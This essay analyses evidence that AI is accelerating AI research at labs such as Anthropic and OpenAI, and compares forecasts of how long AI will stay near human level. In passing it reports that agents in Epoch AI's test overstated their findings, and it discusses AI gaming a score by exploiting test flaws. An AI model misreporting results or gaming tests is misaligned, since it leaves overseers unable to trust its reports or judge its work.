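If AI makes Anthropic's researchers three times as productive and the company also triples their computing power, software progress triples. The extra labour multiplies it by 3^0.55, or about 1.8, and the extra computing power by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to the part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, AI's share falls from 80% to 44%.

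METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because companies can increase the computing power for experiments separately. But Tadepalli infers the increase in computing power from Anthropic's incentives, since the figures are secret. AI could also be credited with both parts of the gain if Anthropic bought the extra computers only because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction matters more for predicting future progress, because if nearly half of the speedup needs extra computers, a shortage of chips or power could slow progress even while AI keeps getting more useful.

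### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure themselves

OpenAI measures how often its agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, finish research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October they succeeded at 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

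OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the two monthly figures may not cover equally difficult work. A doubling understates the improvement if the researchers assigned harder tasks in October than in March, and overstates it if they had learned which tasks to keep for themselves. The first seems somewhat more likely, since OpenAI also found that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

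Researchers also use the agents heavily. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, and some used as much as $23,000 worth a day. Heavy use is better evidence that people find a tool valuable than an opinion poll is. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and researchers can run agents on work that turns out to be worthless.

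OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed, and in October the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measurements of coding and experiments suggest, and says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

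Anthropic measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Patel cites the company's figures of under 1% in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. That is a very rapid rise, but the direct effect on speed would be modest. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly, people would still have 74% of the work to do. Research would go

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast

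A larger speed-up would have to come from Claude helping with work that people lead, or doing research nobody would otherwise have had time for.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It might seem to contradict METR's estimate that overall progress only doubled, but Cotra argues that progress could hardly have doubled unless AI had sped up the researchers far more than that:

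1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling software progress takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.
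3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers would need still more help from AI to maintain the pace, perhaps ten times their unaided speed.

Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. It would be much lower if Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments has also risen. If researchers' productivity and computing power had both tripled, software progress would have tripled too. So a doubling of overall progress could mean that AI makes researchers three times as fast or ten times as fast, depending on how much computing power for experiments has grown, which Anthropic keeps secret.

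Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work every hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The essay described this as very unlikely at the time.

A July note by METR (2026) uses the amount of code instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in code. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and more coding can partly make up for a shortage of other work, their total output rises by a factor of

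8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Every model in the note gives a gain of more than 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, which also depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new code were padding, the amount of useful code would have risen only fourfold, and output would have doubled.

Controlled experiments are a good check on such estimates because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's earlier finding that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20% in early 2025. In a survey by METR (2026), its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew that people had misjudged how much AI helped them in the past.

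METR had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their tasks without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

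METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task, and the goal was unusually easy to measure, but it is good evidence that the gains are real and not just perceived. Because the study compared two AI models, the gain over working without AI could be larger.

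### AI working alone

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do a whole research project, including coming up with the idea. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

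The test sets a high standard, because Epoch AI compared the agents with a published success, and most research projects fail. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. But the misleading reports are a serious weakness whatever the standard, because someone has to check the work before anyone can build on it.

METR also tested how well agents improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, the agents barely added to the progress people had made with an estimated $250,000 worth of effort, and they stopped being worth their cost after spending at most a few thousand dollars. METR ran the test before it could include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do better.

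These tests measured AI alone, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic measured people and AI together. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". AI can still speed up the research a lot by doing the work needed to find out whether an idea is any good.

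Suppose a researcher needs two days to program an experiment and one day to plan it and interpret the result. If AI cuts the programming to a fifth of a day, each experiment takes 1.2 days instead of three, and the researcher can test 2.5 times as many ideas. If the same share of ideas works as before, the researcher finds successful ones 2.5 times as often, even though the AI contributed none of them. The gain would be smaller if the extra ideas were worse, or if the experiments had to wait for computers.

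AI is better at some kinds of programming than others, though, as OpenAI's 75% failure rate on one kind of code shows. It seems to help most when a person can define the task well and quickly check the result. People still define the tasks, so the company can speed up even if AI can't run a research project.

### Is AI research like checkable mathematics?

Patel expects AI to take over the rest of AI research soon, because he thinks this research resembles the mathematics that AI already does well. He accepts Ord's point that AI can prove theorems but can't yet ask deep questions. This gap matters to mathematicians because they value a proof largely for the understanding it brings. But an AI company can use a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter even if nobody knows why it works. Testing many possible improvements would therefore be much more valuable in AI research than proving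 many minor theorems is in mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a mechanism called attention, was already in use. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that the transformer could have been invented two years earlier. Patel thinks AI will find many such missed opportunities, because it is persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. However, the right combination is much easier to see in hindsight. In 2015, attention was one of many promising ideas, and researchers couldn't test every combination at a useful scale.

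In his replies to critics, Patel recounts an objection from a reader, Cindy Wu, that the hard part is choosing what to measure. Developers want AI that is more capable in general, but they can only train it to improve a particular score. A system may raise the score without becoming more capable, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game.

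Patel answers that researchers already have good measures. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is what the first stage of training improves. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argues that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models became useful in many other fields.

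Wu also argued that good measures depend on good data, which AI can't produce on demand. Patel replied by citing a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples, which didn't require expertise in the subjects the text covered. An AI that was good only at AI research might therefore be able to improve the data too. But the study covers only the first stage of training, and teaching a model to do a particular job may require more knowledge of that job.

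Patel's answer is convincing about text prediction, but how well a model predicts text is a poor guide to whether it can do a job. A broad set of tests is harder to game than a single one, yet the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index still failed to meet its standard for employees. Checking an idea is also much slower in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof without new experiments, whereas the only sure test of a training method may be a full-size training run, which can take months. Small trials are cheaper, but what works in them may not work at full scale.

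The tests of AI working alone challenge Patel's argument more directly. Epoch AI's agents and the NanoGPT agents both had a clear measure of success, yet neither group came close to what people had achieved. A good measure lets an AI recognise a better method, but the AI still has to think of one worth testing. Patel could reply that AI was just as unimpressive at mathematics in 2024 and was solving famous open problems two years later. Epoch AI could test that reply by repeating its experiment with the newest models and a human method that none of them has seen.

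## How long do forecasters expect AI to stay near human level?

METR's findings at Anthropic led several well-known forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier in November 2026. Most of these forecasts give only the date when AI will reach some level. Few people have directly estimated the near-human interval or a similar gap, and those who have use different start and end points.

### What researchers expected before language models

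Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such AI would exist one day, then estimate the chance that AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

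| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| Everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |

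These answers imply a typical interval if one assumes that the chance of the step is the same in every year. If *p* is the chance within 2 years, the chance within 30 is then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

For *p* = 10% this gives 79%, close to the 75% that respondents chose. The formula also comes within a few points of the answer from every group except the philosophy conference. On that assumption, superintelligence becomes more likely than not about 13 years after human-level AI for the whole sample, 8½ years for the general-intelligence conferences and 27 years for the most-cited authors.

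The figure for the whole sample therefore depends heavily on who replied. Walsh (2017) noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the largest group of respondents specialised in building general intelligence, and might be predisposed to expect human-level AI early. That group also gave the highest chances of AI quickly surpassing human level.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a broader sample in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey used a much more demanding milestone as its starting point, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after that milestone, and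 the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

The 10% matches the earlier survey, but it doesn't mean the same thing, because this survey set a stricter bar for human-level AI. As Muehlhauser noticed, a machine that met this bar would already be far ahead of people at many tasks, so it would have less distance left to cover. The respondents may have been more sceptical than those of 2012, or they may not have paid much attention to the definition. There is good evidence for the second explanation. Researchers as a group gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years, but a subset who were asked a logically similar question, about automating every occupation, gave even odds only at 122 years. Since rewording the question moved the answer by 77 years, the same people's opinion about a two-year gap is not reliable.

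The respondents also expected AI to take over surgery decades before it took over AI research, but so far the order looks closer to the reverse. Expectations about dates have also changed quickly. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

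For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI. They disagreed about what would happen next, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth. This disagreement concerns the start of the near-human interval or soon after. Company staff see unpublished results, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. With 25 interviews, the split between the two groups is only suggestive.

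### One year in "AI 2027"

The best-known recent forecast that AI will stay near human level only briefly is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, a fictional company's AI takes over all of the company's coding and then improves until it is superintelligent, both during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year when they published the scenario, but their median dates were somewhat later.

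In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. On a standard programming benchmark, the predicted rise was from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and in August they put it between 70% and 90%.

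At 65% of the scenario's pace, a gap of 12 months becomes about 18. Lifland and Kokotajlo first calculated that the gap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This assumes that the scenario got the relative lengths of its stages right. The grades cover only the run-up to full coding automation, and good predictions about revenue in 2025 are weak evidence about what AI will do once it runs its own research. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed about that stage, with Kokotajlo's median for the gap at about one year and Lifland's at about two.

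### Extrapolation, model and judgement

The group's later updates mostly concern the start of the gap, which they call the Automated Coder. A leading company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to forecast the date. They take the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

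5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. Kokotajlo's full forecast, which also weighed time horizons and revenue, had a median of November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a one in ten chance of a date after October 2070. The authors also changed their model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a new training run. This made very short gaps less likely.

Then METR published its report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of "AI 2027". The update of November 10 uses two milestones beyond the Automated Coder:

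- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

All the authors now expect an SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They used several methods to make these forecasts.

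| Method | Kind | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps rising at the recent rate | Extrapolation | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Extrapolation | Mid-2028 |
| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Extrapolation | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more speed-up than the last | Extrapolation | July or December 2027 |
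| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | Model | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, filtered to match the 1.7 | Model | February 2027 |
| The authors' overall view | Judgement | Probably in 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because several methods use the same small body of evidence from Anthropic. The filtered model's results warrant the most caution. The model simulates many futures with different settings, and the authors kept only those in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The remaining futures may be the realistic ones, or the model may be wrong in some way that filtering doesn't correct. The authors examined several explanations for the earlier forecast's error but reached no firm conclusions.

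In the typical future that passes the filter, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with Epoch AI's test, in which models working alone fell far short of a method that people had invented. The filter also depends on the speed-up of 1.7. If AI accounts for only 44% of a doubled pace, as Tadepalli's reasoning implies, the speed-up from AI is about 1.4. Adding the condition that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May made the predicted dates later.

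Forecasts of two dates also give some information about the gap between them. Suppose one of the authors gives a 70% chance of an SAR in 2027 (an invented figure, since the authors' summary has only "likely") and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year. TED-AI should come after an SAR, since AI research is one of the tasks it has to master. So in about five of every seven futures with an SAR in 2027, TED-AI follows within months. This forecasts how fast AI goes from replacing AI researchers to beating experts in other fields, but gives little indication of how soon AI would be far above those experts.

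Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He points out that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. He also thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing the speed-up.

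### Cotra's two contributions

Ajeya Cotra sees a problem with measuring the time between "AGI" and "superintelligence", because both terms are slippery (*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, 2026). People who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something mild by it, so they expect a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. Cotra would instead measure AI's effects in the world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra would ask how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

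On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and centuries of progress then follow in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI needs robots, factories and chip plants to speed up its own improvement, so the change takes years and is visible in the physical world earlier. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no such jump, and think automated science might raise the pace of progress modestly or merely stop it from falling.

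Cotra's yardstick is far easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it combines ability with physical delay. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer George Hotz (writing as geohot, 2026) argues that supply and manufacturing delays, rather than human speed, usually hold hardware back. Suppliers send the wrong part, a ship from China takes three weeks, and a factory needs three months to make a chip. If he is right, the fields on Cotra's list might make only two or three years of progress a year, even with AI far cleverer than any engineer. The change would then look slow by Cotra's yardstick, even though AI had stayed near human level only briefly.

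Cotra also argues from METR's report that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This result depends heavily on the compounding. Suppose, hypothetically, that superintelligence is six years away at the old pace and that the current pace is twice the old one. If the pace stayed constant, superintelligence would take three years, and it could arrive within a year only if the pace kept rising.

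| What happens to the pace | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| It stays at double | 3 years |
| It doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 21 months |
| It doubles after every one year's worth of progress | 12 months |

In the last row, the first year's worth of progress takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled doesn't show which row is right, because it compares one average pace with another. The table also leaves out any limit on how fast experiments or training runs can get.

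### Christiano and Patel change their minds

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI do what people intend, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He says the danger was once hypothetical but is now severe, even over the next 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

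Christiano gives a one-third probability to superintelligence arriving within 12 months of November 2026, when AI had not reached parity with humans across most cognitive tasks. If it does arrive in that time, the near-human period will last less than 12 months. The other two thirds of his probability could be compatible with a period of almost any length. He takes a short period seriously because automation is increasing both the quality and the quantity of the labour that goes into AI research.

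Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. He expected automated research to fit about six years of progress, as much as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, into one year. An analogy with mathematics persuaded him, so his forecast depends on how well that analogy holds.

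Patel calls the result superintelligence, but his stated bar is only that AI be at least as good as the best expert in each field. AI would still be near human level at that point, unless it were already far ahead, but he expects it to pull ahead of people quickly afterwards.

### Why others expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated these questions with Kokotajlo in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises Erdil as giving around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

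Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. For one to happen, AI would have to use the same computers and real-world data so much more efficiently that the loop of AI improving AI continued through many factors of ten, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Estimates of the returns to research support his caution, since most of their ranges include both acceleration and slowdown. Kokotajlo accepts some uncertainty but expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

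Erdil expects AI to keep improving. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the distribution service Steam and can control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. AI could be far ahead of people in mathematics and programming for most of the 14 years until his date of 2040, while people still did the last few jobs, so that date isn't a forecast that AI will stay near human level until then.

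In a note from September 2026, Arvind Narayanan predicts that AI could do 100% of the defined tasks in most cognitive jobs without any sudden change. People can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify, and they would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to describe but still essential. He cites programming as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but teams release software only moderately faster, and he sees no clear improvement for users.

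The precedent is a good reason not to equate the share of code that AI writes with the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence about a system like an SAR, which by definition can also do the work between the tasks. Narayanan would probably reply that such a system is much further away than the automation figures suggest. He also expects a team's measured output to grow faster than its real progress, partly because people who use similar AI models end up with similar ideas.

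### Different clocks

Part of the disagreement comes from where each forecaster starts and stops counting.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI is vastly better at all tasks | 10% chance within 2 years |
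| Lifland and Kokotajlo | AI takes over all coding at a leading company | Superintelligence | About 2 years and 1 year |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | AI matches the best experts in every field | Roughly a year |

Lifland and Kokotajlo count from when AI takes over coding, which could happen while it is still bad at many other jobs, so their near-human intervals should be shorter than the gaps in the table. Much of Patel's year might also pass before AI matches humans on most tasks. Müller and Bostrom's wording is closest to the near-human interval, but their answers are the most out of date.

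Even with better definitions, Kokotajlo and Erdil would still differ about how long improvement can continue on fixed hardware, and both would differ from Narayanan about whether people will remain necessary. Later events also quickly outdated the evidence behind each earlier forecast. For instance, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to November 2027 by August.

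### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The shortest forecasts assume developers will work as fast as they can. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Either policy could make the forecasts wrong even if the reasoning behind them is sound.

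The effect on the interval depends on what stops. If going from typical to top experts takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, it takes about two years at the current pace. Without better algorithms, effective compute would grow only 3.75-fold a year, and the crossing would take

2 / log₁₀(3.75) ≈ 3.5 years

The difference would be much larger if automated research could otherwise have made the crossing in six months. But a pause on algorithms alone would not hold AI at human level, because developers could still train larger models. They would also have to limit training runs.

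The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. A two-year pause that begins after parity adds up to two years to the near-human interval. The same pause completed before parity only delays the interval, and might shorten it, because if companies kept buying hardware at the same rate, they would have about 14 times as much computing power when research resumed, enough to run many more AI researchers and experiments.

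A company that slows down alone may not lengthen the period near human level for anyone else. Christiano told Patel that if a developer built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, there would be a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. He therefore wants developers to pause before they build such a system, while there is less to steal.
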